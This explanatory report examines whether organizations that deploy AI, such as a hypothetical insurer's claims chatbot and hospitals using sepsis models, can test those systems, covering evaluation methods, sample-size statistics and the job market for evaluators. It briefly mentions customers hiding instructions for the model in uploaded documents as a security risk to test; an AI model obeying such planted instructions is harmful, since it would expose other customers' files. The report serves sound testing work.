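# Can organizations that use AI test what they use? The shortage of evaluation skills outside the AI labs

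## What an organization must test when it uses someone else's AI model

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how often they fail and how much harm a failure causes. The companies that train large AI models employ specialists to do this, and government institutes and research groups test the same models. But most organizations that use AI did not build it. A hospital, a bank or a city agency buys a model or a finished product, connects it to its own records and gives it to staff or customers. The organization must decide where the system runs, what it can access and who checks its output. The seller can supply only part of the evidence for those decisions.

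A *developer* is an organization that trains an AI model or builds an AI product for others to use (a "provider" in European Union law). A *deployer* is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work or services, usually one that someone else built. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that deploying companies rarely have the information they would need from developers to test a system where it is used.

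Suppose a regional insurer buys a language model, an AI model that produces text in reply to text, to run the chatbot on its claims page. A customer with a flooded kitchen asks whether the policy covers the damage. The insurer's software sends the question to the model developer's computers, along with standing instructions written by the insurer (the *system prompt*) and passages from the customer's policy. The model's reply then appears on the customer's screen. The chatbot can also look up the status of a claim, open a new one, or pass the conversation to a human claims handler. The insurer and the figures given for it below are imaginary.

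### Which tests only the deployer can run

*Model evaluation* means testing a model on its own, usually by its developer, for capabilities and general risks. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides most of this work into tests of what a model can do, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and tests of how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters or deceives. The insurer has little reason to repeat these tests, because the developer would do them better and none of them would show whether the chatbot explains the flood exclusion correctly.

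An insurer that runs a chatbot on someone else's model needs *application testing*, which covers the whole system as the insurer runs it: model, instructions, data, connected tools, users and staff. The tests check whether the chatbot finds this year's policy wording or last year's, whether it opens a second claim when a customer repeats a request, and whether a stranger can get it to disclose someone else's file. The developer cannot run these tests because it has neither the policy documents nor a test copy of the claims system. An outside firm could if the insurer lent it both, but someone at the insurer would still have to decide which answers count as failures.

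*Local validation* is a narrower check, in which the deployer tests a bought model's accuracy and fairness on the deployer's own data and population. The insurer might take 500 questions that customers asked last year, have experienced claims handlers write the right answers, and compare the model's answers with theirs, separately for each line of insurance and each language. If it also compares results between sexes, races or other groups, that part is a *bias audit*.

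*Monitoring* means measuring a system's performance and errors after launch. A developer may record the traffic through its servers, but only the insurer learns that a customer complained or that a handler later reversed what the chatbot had told someone. *Human oversight* means having people with the knowledge and authority to notice, correct or stop the system's errors. Here those people are the handlers who take over difficult conversations and the manager who can switch the chatbot off. The insurer needs to test this oversight too, for example by slipping wrong answers into the handlers' review queue and counting how many they catch.

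All of this is called *AI assurance*. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), defines it as the tools and techniques to "measure, evaluate, and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". A deployer can do it in-house. If an organization that neither built nor uses the system does the work, it is called *third-party assurance*.

The deployer also has to decide how much error to tolerate, which depends on the use. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that may need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A developer can't set one acceptable failure rate even for the insurer's chatbot, because a wrong answer about office hours is a nuisance, while a wrong answer about the deadline for reporting a loss could make a customer lose the whole claim.

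### Why a developer's results may not carry over

A dispute over election information shows how much test results can depend on how the tester accesses a model. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI products that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterms. The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The two rates apply different definitions of failure to the same answers, and the insurer faces the same choice of definition with its deadlines. Claude, Anthropic's model, was wrong or outdated in one in three voting answers,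 and ChatGPT in one in ten.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported Anthropic's response that part of the test had used the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards cannot explain much of Claude's error rate.

In early 2024, journalists at Proof News had experts rate more than 130 AI answers to voting questions. AI companies objected that the journalists had used developer interfaces, which lacked the election safeguards. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a second round, which put six questions to four consumer chatbots. Some answers improved. When asked about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, the chatbot versions of Claude and ChatGPT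 correctly said that the state bans clothing supporting a candidate near polling places, which the developer versions had missed. But neither chatbot sent voters to the official partner sites that its maker had promised. Six questions are too few to measure the difference between the interfaces, and the rounds were several weeks apart, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Testing a model through the developer interface to judge what voters see may be unfair to the company, since voters use the chatbot. But the insurer buys access through the developer interface, so that test is relevant to it. In its *election safeguards update*, Anthropic wrote that its deployed models run with "additional monitoring and our system prompt" on top of what they learned in training. A business that builds its own chatbot writes its own system prompt, and it cannot assume that the protections in the developer's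 consumer product come with the model. It has to find out which ones do, build the rest, and test them.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the gap with much tighter controls. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and a benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat window, within seconds of each other. They did this five times, with memory off and web search off wherever the product allowed it. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the API's answers agreed from run to run 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT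 5.4. The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chat window by using publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts and changing the settings for randomness and reasoning. These changes affected some scores but did not reliably close the gap.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed pseudo-scientific claims through the API and in the web chat window. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, whereas Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Because the difference can go in either direction, a deployer has no standard correction to apply to a published score. Part of the difference may come from mismatched versions, since the companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window.

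All these comparisons concern the developers' own products. The insurer adds further layers, of which the documents it gives the model are probably the most important. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) shows how to isolate their effect. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question.) The benchmark tests each question with no documents, with a harmful document on the subject, with a safe document on the subject, and with a randomly chosen safe document. The insurer could do the same with the right policy clause, an expired clause, an irrelevant clause and no clause. The benchmark gives the model the documents directly, because a poor search tool might miss the harmful one and make the model look safer than it is. The insurer also has to test its search tool, because that tool could fetch last year's wording when a customer asks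 a question.

A model's performance can also depend on who is using it. In the voting test, 32% of the answers to Spanish questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An insurer with many Spanish-speaking customers would miss a gap like this if it tested only in English.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that each step from the model to the conversation to the workplace adds variation in behavior that tests at the previous step cannot detect. The paper does not dismiss model-level testing, and buyers should not either. A 3.4-point average gap is small enough for published scores to be useful in drawing up a shortlist, but too large for an insurer that will accept only one seriously wrong answer in a hundred.

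### What the interface shows, and what an update changes

Through an API, the insurer can see the text it sends and receives, the model's name and a few settings. It can repeat a question a thousand times and keep every answer. It cannot see the training data, the model's internal workings, or any filtering and routing on the developer's side. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the view that this "black-box" access rules out rigorous testing of many properties that matter for safety. This probably hampers a claims department less than a national safety institute, because a wrong statement about coverage is visible in the answer itself. Still, the insurer cannot trace the cause of an error or rule out a rare failure that some untried wording would trigger.

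The insurer at least knows its own half of the system, while an outsider who wants to check a finished chatbot does not know all of the product's settings. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), on health advice, points out that researchers can imitate a consumer product's settings through an API but cannot fully reproduce them, because the makers do not document them all.

Even a model's name may not show which version an organization is using. Among the API models that Wang and colleagues used, one had a date in its name (gpt-5.4-2026-03-05) and another ended in "latest". A dated name is meant to stay with one version, but a name ending in "latest" can lead to a different model next month without the insurer changing anything. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* records such a case in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Users still reached Grok in the same place, but the version answering them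 changed, and its stance on the tested claims shifted.

An update may improve the model on average and still break something the insurer relied on. A new version might less strictly follow the instruction never to promise a payout, or phrase its requests to the claims system differently. Kalkar and colleagues say that findings about one version need review when a new version goes into use or the technology changes in other ways. For the insurer, those other changes include an edited system prompt, a new policy booklet or a newly connected tool. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to record the version, the permitted uses, the users, the data and tools, the controls, and what the test left out. With this record and a fixed set of test conversations, the insurer can compare the old and new versions before it switches. Running a small number of the same conversations every day would help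 it notice unannounced changes.

### How many test conversations are enough

Suppose the insurer samples 200 test conversations and claims handlers find serious errors in four. The observed failure rate is 2%, but another 200 conversations might have produced one failure or eight. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: over many repeated samples, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

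(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.02), n the number of conversations (200) and z the constant for 95% confidence (1.96). The result is 2.9% plus or minus 2.1 points, or about 0.8% to 5%. If the chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a year, that means somewhere between 400 and 2,500 serious errors, and the insurer might launch at the lower figure and refuse to at the higher.

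A test that finds no failures still leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent conversations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. So 300 conversations without a failure are still compatible with a rate near 1%, or about 500 serious errors a year. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. If only 20 of the conversations were in Spanish and none failed, the true rate for Spanish speakers could still be as high as 14%.

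Comparing two versions takes more work than measuring one. The insurer would need roughly 1,140 separate conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% after an update. A claims handler who spent five minutes on each conversation would need about 190 hours to read both sets. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, could shorten the job but also makes errors.

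The arithmetic also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Asking forty questions five times each does not produce 200 independent pieces of evidence about customers. Repeating a question shows whether a customer who asked it again would get the same answer, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely report repeated runs. Conversations that a security tester writes to trick the chatbot can reveal a weakness, but their success rate does not estimate how often ordinary customers will encounter one.

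### The skills the job needs

The insurer's test requires several skills that one person seldom has. Subject knowledge comes first, because somebody has to recognize when a fluent answer about storm damage is wrong. Somebody also has to design the test, turning the worry that "it might mislead people" into specific conversations, with rules for passing and failing that two graders would apply the same way. Deciding how many conversations to sample and how to read the result takes statistics. Software skill is needed to run and log thousands of conversations, and to build a copy of the claims system in which a mistaken claim does no damage. Security skill is needed to test what happens when a customer tries to get at other people's files or hides instructions to the model in an uploaded document. Finally, someone involved needs the authority to stop a launch, which depends more on rank than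 training, because otherwise the sales department can ignore the findings.

An insurer already employs many of these people. Its actuaries know more about sampling than most software engineers do, and its claims handlers know the policies. But it may have nobody who has designed a test for a system that can answer the same question differently each time. DSIT's 2024 survey of 1,347 UK business leaders is consistent with this. It found that 94% were familiar with performance testing, 62% with bias audits, and only 35% with red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. The share who could use each method is probably lower, since these figures measure only familiarity.

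DSIT's findings also point to causes other than a lack of skill. Most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputation, which is a reason to test only what might reach the newspapers. Outside testers had limited access to information about new models. Adan and colleagues found a related obstacle in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access behind them achieved at most partial independence, however good the design, and more training would not have changed that. When hospitals, banks, government agencies and employers take on the insurer's task, do they lack skill, or do they lack money, access, method or motive?

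## The labor market for people who can test AI

If organizations cannot find people to test the AI they use, jobs for testers should stay open and their pay should rise. The published figures measure something slightly different. Researchers count job advertisements that mention AI ethics or governance (the policies, roles and checks by which an organization controls its use of AI), and professional associations survey people in the field. Both methods mostly pick up people who write policies, assess legal risks and keep records. Some of these people could also design a test for the insurer's claims chatbot, but the figures do not show how many.

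### What the job advertisements count

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) covers about 4.46 million US job postings from 2018 to 2023 that listed at least one of 72 AI skills. The postings came from Lightcast, an analytics company that gathers job advertisements from more than 65,000 websites. Wiese and colleagues searched them for 30 ethics keywords and 58 governance keywords. The ethics search matched 388,107 postings and the governance search matched 367,439, with 114,913 matching both. Counting the overlap once gives about 640,000 postings over six years, or roughly 107,000 a year, which is consistent with the paper's headline claim that US employers seek more than 100,000 such professionals annually. The share of AI postings that asked for ethics or governance skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023.

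Finance and insurance had the highest concentration in 2023, with governance terms in 0.83% of all the sector's job advertisements and ethics terms in 0.66%. The information sector came next, with 0.53% for governance and 0.63% for ethics.

The keywords are broad. The examples in the paper include privacy, transparency, compliance, risk management and stakeholder engagement, so an advertisement for a data scientist who knows some privacy law can count. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully separate specialists from people for whom ethics or governance is a small part of the job. Among the skills that stand out in the governance postings are project management, people management and even environmental regulation, which suggests that the search also caught general compliance jobs. Neither the governance list nor the ethics list has a category for software testing or statistics.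 (The paper also prints the same five percentages for the top occupations in both fields, probably a copying error, so its ranking of occupations deserves little weight.)

A narrower count of Lightcast's data gives a much smaller number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, found AI skills in 2.56% of US job postings in 2025. The smallest of its ten skill clusters, "AI ethics, governance, and regulations", appeared in 0.05% of all postings. The report's state figures imply a total of about 995,000 AI postings, so the cluster accounts for around 20,000, about a fifth of the annual figure from Wiese and colleagues. AI hiring did not shrink between the two counts, so they probably differ because Lightcast's cluster covers skills specific to AI governance, while the earlier study counted any AI job that also asked for something like risk management.

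Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety" appeared in 0.9% of AI-related postings across 22 countries. In the United States, the share was highest in legal jobs (3.5%) and in banking and finance (2.3%). It was lower in technology jobs, where an employer would probably advertise for someone to build and run tests.

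All these counts share some weaknesses. Lightcast's data count a posting as an AI job if it lists a single AI skill, and they omit jobs that employers do not advertise online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. If an insurer asks one of its actuaries to test its chatbot, the counts miss that work. The wording of advertisements can also change without any change in hiring. From 2026, Ontario required employers to disclose when they use AI to screen applicants, and Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of the province's postings with AI terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026.

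One widely repeated growth figure is a misreading. Stanford HAI wrote in its highlights that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17% in 2025", and IAPP's *A view from DC* cited this as evidence of a maturing profession. The number comes from a survey of about 500 organizations, described in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Respondents named the part of their organization with primary responsibility for AI governance, and the share naming a dedicated governance role rose from 14% to 17%. A company could move into that group by giving an existing employee a new title.

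### Governance staff and evaluators

Nous Research, an AI developer, has advertised for a model evaluation engineer who would decide which tasks need tests, write or generate the test cases, and grade the results with automatic checks, human reviewers or an LLM judge. The engineer would also analyze failures in depth and find ways to fix them. Because the job is at a developer, it lacks requirements that a deployer would add, such as knowledge of insurance claims. But its duties overlap very little with the skills that stand out in governance advertisements.

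The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in the UK, but it does not separate those who test systems from those who review paperwork or sell the service. Research on AI auditors that the government commissioned with the Alan Turing Institute does distinguish governance audit roles, which put more weight on leadership and strategy, from technical assessment roles, which need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Assurance firms, particularly small ones, told the government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right mix of skills.

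Estimates of the number of AI workers in the United States depend heavily on who is counted. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) count only people who help to build AI systems and estimate about 519,000. Their research center's earlier method, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million. For the new estimate, experts labeled 1,023 job advertisements by their duties. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on US postings from 2010 to early 2026. In a small hand-checked sample, the classifier found 96% of the AI development jobs, and 86% of the postings it flagged were for such jobs. To estimate the number of workers, the researchers assumed that AI development jobs make up the same share of each occupation's current staff as of its postings. Nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI roles.

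Their definition includes specialists in model benchmarking, so it would probably cover the engineer at Nous Research but not a hospital statistician who checks a model the hospital bought, because that job does not help to build the system. But if experts labeled job advertisements by whether they include testing duties, the same kind of classifier could estimate how many employers want an evaluator and which industries they are in.

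Surveys of the governance profession are also hard to interpret. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) comes from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI. In spring 2024, the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and found that 77% of their organizations were working on AI governance. The summary gives 23.5% as the share of respondents who had trouble finding qualified AI professionals, but a chart in the same report shows 31%. Credo AI sells governance software and the IAPP offers a professional certificate in AI governance, so both benefit if employers think they need more AI governance.

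People who answer a governance survey are also more likely to work somewhere that does governance. And "working on AI governance" can mean very little, since some companies in the report have a written policy but no dedicated employees. The difficulties respondents had in reporting on AI governance are better evidence about testing. The most common, at 61%, was a lack of tangible metrics. An organization that regularly tested its systems would at least have failure rates to report.

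According to the same report, half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Many of these teams are already stretched. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Some of that drop could reflect a different mix of respondents, but other answers also suggest that teams are stretched. 47% of respondents called their technical privacy team understaffed, and half expected a budget cut in the next year, while 22% expected an increase. Technical expertise was the skill these teams most often lacked. A privacy team that has lost people and is short of engineers can check whether the insurer's contract allows the developer to keep customer data, but it would struggle to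 write 500 test conversations and grade the answers.

Some employers find testers elsewhere on their own staff. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company that the IAPP and Credo AI profiled, any employee can join a "Purple Team" that uses AI tools and tries to break them before the company releases them. The account comes from the company and includes no measure of how many faults the volunteers catch. Volunteers who know their company's customers could cover part of the insurer's job, especially writing realistic questions and recognizing wrong answers, but they would still need someone to decide how many conversations to sample and what the results mean.

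### Competition for technical staff

Someone who can write software, analyze samples and find faults in language models can usually get a job building AI products too. An organization that uses AI therefore competes for evaluators with companies that may never advertise an evaluation job.

The Big Four accounting firms are among those competitors. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of 50,000 job advertisements by Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC in six English-speaking countries. A language model classified the advertisements, and journalists checked a random 500 by hand. Jobs with AI as a core requirement made up almost 7% of the postings in 2025, up from less than 2% in 2022, while audit jobs made up just under 3%. About four-fifths of the AI jobs required coding. PwC's global chair, Mohamed Kande, said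 in 2025 that the firm was looking for "hundreds and hundreds" of AI engineers and could not find them.

Few of these advertisements seem to be for testers. Most of the jobs that combined auditing with AI involved building AI tools for audits. One of the firms also warned that a single advertisement can cover several positions, and that firms fill some jobs through recruiters or by retraining staff. The analysis is therefore better evidence that employers are competing for people with an evaluator's skills than that they are trying to hire evaluators. If PwC struggles to hire engineers, a regional insurer or a county hospital offering the same pay will probably struggle more.

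Employers are hiring much faster to install AI than to govern it. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* reports that postings for forward-deployed engineers, who fit AI systems into an organization's data and daily work, rose from about 300 to more than 5,000 in a year. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that the share of US postings mentioning skills related to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions) rose from 0.06% in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025. That was nearly 90,000 postings, more than four times as many as mentioned skills in the ethics and governance cluster. Some of the engineers will test what they install, but they have less reason to look for problems that would stop a system when their job is to get it running.

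### Pay and vacancies as a test of shortage

An employer who complains of a shortage may mean only that nobody suitable applied at the pay on offer, so economists also look at pay and vacancies. When a skill is scarce, employers outbid one another, and pay for it rises relative to pay for comparable work. Vacancies also stay open unusually long, even at employers that offer the going rate.

Suppose the insurer advertises for a test designer at $90,000 and gets no suitable applicants in six months. If it then offers $130,000 and gets three good candidates, the problem was its pay. If the higher offer also fails, and other employers have raised theirs too, the skill is scarce, at least until more people learn it. Scarcity is harder to judge from pay at public hospitals and government agencies, which often have fixed pay scales, so their vacancies can stay open for years without pushing up pay.

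The pay premium for AI skills in general has grown, as would be expected in a shortage. PwC's 2025 analysis, cited in the recruitment blog post *Fastest growing AI roles in 2026* (2026), found that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than comparable jobs without them, up from 25% a year earlier. That figure covers everyone from machine learning engineers to people who only use AI tools, and some of the premium may reflect differences between workers or companies rather than the skills themselves.

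Pay for governance staff shows much less sign of a shortage. In a survey by the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson, *2026 Data Privacy and AI Governance Salary and bonus trends* (2026), 94% of planned increases in base salary were between 1% and 4%, and the other 6% were between 5% and 10%. Employers facing a severe shortage would normally offer larger raises to keep people, although raises for current staff can understate what a new hire would get. Barclay Simpson also reports slightly higher bonuses for AI governance staff than for privacy staff. But the percentages in its AI governance breakdown (14, 43, 14 and 29) are all rounded sevenths, so they may come from as few as seven people.

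Salary levels are weaker evidence of a shortage than changes in salary. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025) gives an average base salary of $190,000 for AI governance professionals in legal and compliance work, which is high, but experienced lawyers were already well paid before they worked on AI. On the recruitment platform hackajob, senior AI professionals in the United States typically earn $150,000 to $185,000, while British ones at middle and senior level earn £70,000 to £90,000. These figures cover AI professionals of all kinds. The platform advises engineers to learn evaluation because employers want it, but it profits when engineers look for jobs.

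None of these pay figures separates evaluators from other workers, so they don't show how much more an AI lab or consultancy pays a tester than a hospital does. The posting counts don't show how long jobs stay open, so a rise in advertisements could mean that employers cannot fill old vacancies, or that they are filling them quickly and creating new ones. The evidence supports a general shortage of people with AI skills but gives little sign of one among governance staff. Evaluators need many of the same technical skills as the people who build AI, so they are probably expensive to hire, but nobody has measured the market for them directly.

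### Training and future supply

Training more people can end a shortage if they can find out what to learn, but the UK government found no clear route into AI auditing. Certificates in AI governance and courses in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit each cover part of the work. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because relevant courses are expensive and teach little of practical use. The government plans to bring professional bodies together to define the necessary skills and eventually to certify people who have them. Certification should help employers recognize competent auditors, but it will not help the insurer much if it assesses knowledge of regulations rather than the ability to design a test.

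Future evaluators need not all be new graduates. Application testing also draws on statisticians, nurses, claims handlers and others who never studied computer science. Some experienced software workers may also be looking for a new specialty. Axios' *The dimming job market's bright spot* (2025) cites data from the staffing company ManpowerGroup showing that overall technology hiring had fallen 27% in a year, while mentions of AI skills in postings rose 16% in three months. A software tester who knows how to write test cases and track down faults would have less to learn than a new graduate, but may lack an employer willing to pay for the switch.

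### The case that demand is what is missing

On the rival view, deployers have few testers because few of them have to test. A company that skips testing immediately saves a tester's salary, while the harm from an undetected error may fall on a customer who never learns that the chatbot was wrong. Indeed Hiring Lab similarly describes AI risks as costs that companies impose on society without fully bearing them. Unless a regulator, insurer or large customer demands test results, a manager who wants to hire a tester has to justify an expense whose main benefit is preventing problems.

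Employers' spending supports this view. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, only 10 of 671 respondents said their organization would need no additional AI governance staff in the next year. On average, respondents expected to need about ten people for the work. Yet only 8% of organizations were recruiting an AI governance professional, and 64% of respondents called their budget insufficient. Recruitment rose with the budget, from 6% of organizations that spent less than $100,000 on AI governance to 38% of those that spent more than $5 million. The small pay raises in Barclay Simpson's survey and the shrinking privacy teams in ISACA's also fit a market in which employers want more governance but are unwilling to pay much for it.

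Weak demand could also explain the poor training. Colleges have little reason to design courses for a job that few employers advertise, and software testers have little reason to take them. If so, public funding for courses would mostly produce certificate holders without jobs. Requiring employers to test the AI they use would do more, because they would have to pay for the skill and workers would then have a reason to learn it.

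The gap between staff needed and staff recruited is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because organizations can also give existing employees new duties. The survey is also from 2024. In the later McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reports, 59% of respondents cited knowledge and training gaps as an obstacle to responsible AI, making it the most common answer, compared with 48% for budget constraints and 14% for a lack of executive support. These answers suggest that skill matters, though "knowledge and training gaps" could refer to ordinary staff who misuse a chatbot as easily as to a lack of evaluators. The low figure for lack of executive support also doesn't show that the work is funded, since executives can support responsible AI without giving it a budget.

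Indeed Hiring Lab did not find that job advertisements mention responsible AI more often in countries with stricter AI laws, whichever measure of national regulation it used. It suggests that reputation may matter more, and that multinational companies may post the same advertisement everywhere. The finding weakens the claim that AI legislation in general creates jobs. But the comparison used data up to March 2025 and broad measures such as the number of AI laws passed, which do not show whether a deployer has to test anything. Finance, an industry with detailed rules and demanding supervisors, ranks near the top in both Indeed's figures and those of Wiese and colleagues. This is consistent with regulation creating demand but does not prove it, because banks also have more money and more models than most organizations.

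Skill and demand are also hard to separate, because an employer needs some knowledge of testing to see that it needs a tester. The insurer will not advertise for one until someone there realizes that the developer's benchmark scores do not cover the flood exclusion. Many employers seem to be at an earlier stage. HR Dive reports an Indeed finding that about a quarter of US job postings that mention AI do not make clear what the worker would do with it. Such an employer may have no vacancy or budget for testing because nobody there understands what is missing.

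Weak demand explains the market for governance staff better than scarcity does, but both probably limit the hiring of people who can design and run tests. Few deployers are looking for such people, and those that start looking will have to compete with companies that want to hire them to build AI. A rule that forced many deployers to test at once would show which limit matters more. Scarcity would be the main limit if pay for test designers jumped and positions still went unfilled, whereas weak demand would have been the main limit if retrained staff and contractors took on the work within a year or so at ordinary pay.

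## American hospitals checking the prediction tools they buy

For decades, hospitals have used statistical models to predict patients' risks. Such a model uses data from a patient's electronic health record, where staff keep test results, notes and orders. It estimates the chance that the patient will fall, return soon after discharge or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most hospitals that use these models get at least some from the company that sold them their record system.

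Testing should be easier for a hospital than for the insurer with the claims chatbot. The hospital already employs people who analyze data and review the quality of care, and it can usually find out later whether a prediction came true. It also has a strong reason to test, because a missed case of sepsis can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit.

### The steps of local validation

The hospital first runs the model silently, scoring real patients without showing the scores to doctors or nurses. IT staff and the vendor's engineers connect the model to the records, and an analyst saves each score with the time it appeared. The scores stay hidden because a warning can change a patient's treatment. If a nurse sees an alert and the patient gets antibiotics in time, sepsis may never develop, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

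The analyst then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Doctors have to decide what counts as sepsis, and someone has to read a sample of charts to check that the computer found the right cases. Reading 500 charts at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours. The analyst also has to check that the alerts came before the doctors acted, since an alert is useless if the patient is already on antibiotics.

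Three measures are common. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have or develop sepsis. The *AUC* (or AUROC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

A vendor cannot promise a positive predictive value, because it depends on how common the condition is among the hospital's patients:

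positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. Its alerts would be right 14% of the time on a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, and 47% of the time on a ward where 10% do.

The next check is *calibration*, or whether the predicted risks match the real ones. Among patients given a 20% risk, about one in five should develop the condition. A model can rank patients well and still predict twice the real risk for all of them, which would mislead a hospital that uses the scores to decide how many follow-up nurses to hire.

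The analyst repeats these comparisons for different groups of patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) pilots a checklist for this work on models that predict readmission within 30 days. The analyst also has to ask whether the model predicts the right thing. Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025), a podcast interview with the health policy researcher Paige Nong, describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra help with chronic illness by predicting their future costs instead of their illness. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore cost less, so they had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same help. An analyst who compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found nothing wrong.

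Doctors and nurses then choose the score at which the model raises an alarm. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) shows the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in an emergency department. At an alarm threshold of 5% predicted risk, the model caught 76.4% of cases and raised about ten false alarms a day. At 3.6%, it caught 80.1% and raised about twelve. The model's AUC was 0.953, but fewer than 6% of the alarms at the 5% threshold were right, because severe sepsis was rare among the patients. Triage nurses caught 54.3% of cases with about six false alarms a day. Hospitals need comparisons like this because a model is worth buying only if it improves on what the staff already do.

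The hospital keeps measuring the model's performance after launch because patients, record-keeping and the model itself can all change. The results are harder to interpret than those of the silent test, since staff now act on the alerts. The hospital can at least track how many alerts the model sends, how many of those alerts staff dismiss and how many cases the model misses.

Hospitals usually spread responsibility for this work across several groups. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief, found that among hospitals that used predictive models, 66% made a special committee accountable for evaluating them, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff, with many naming more than one. Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centers found that some had a standing committee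 that reviewed every tool, while others left the decision to one person.

Published figures for the cost of validating a single model are hard to find. The closest comes from a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported in *AI Risk Alert* (Pennic, 2025). The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its combined IT and quality budgets on AI governance and safety in 2026, but that covers much more than testing. Hospitals may also lack the equipment to test models. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI, while under half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

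### What outside tests found in Epic's sepsis model

About half of American hospitals use Epic Systems' record system, and many of them turned on its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers in Michigan published an independent test of the model. They found an AUC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the standard alert setting, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024).

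Those percentages would mean a lot of wasted work. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year, of whom 700 develop sepsis. The model would flag about 1,900 patients, but only about 230 of them would have sepsis, and it would miss the other 470 or so cases.

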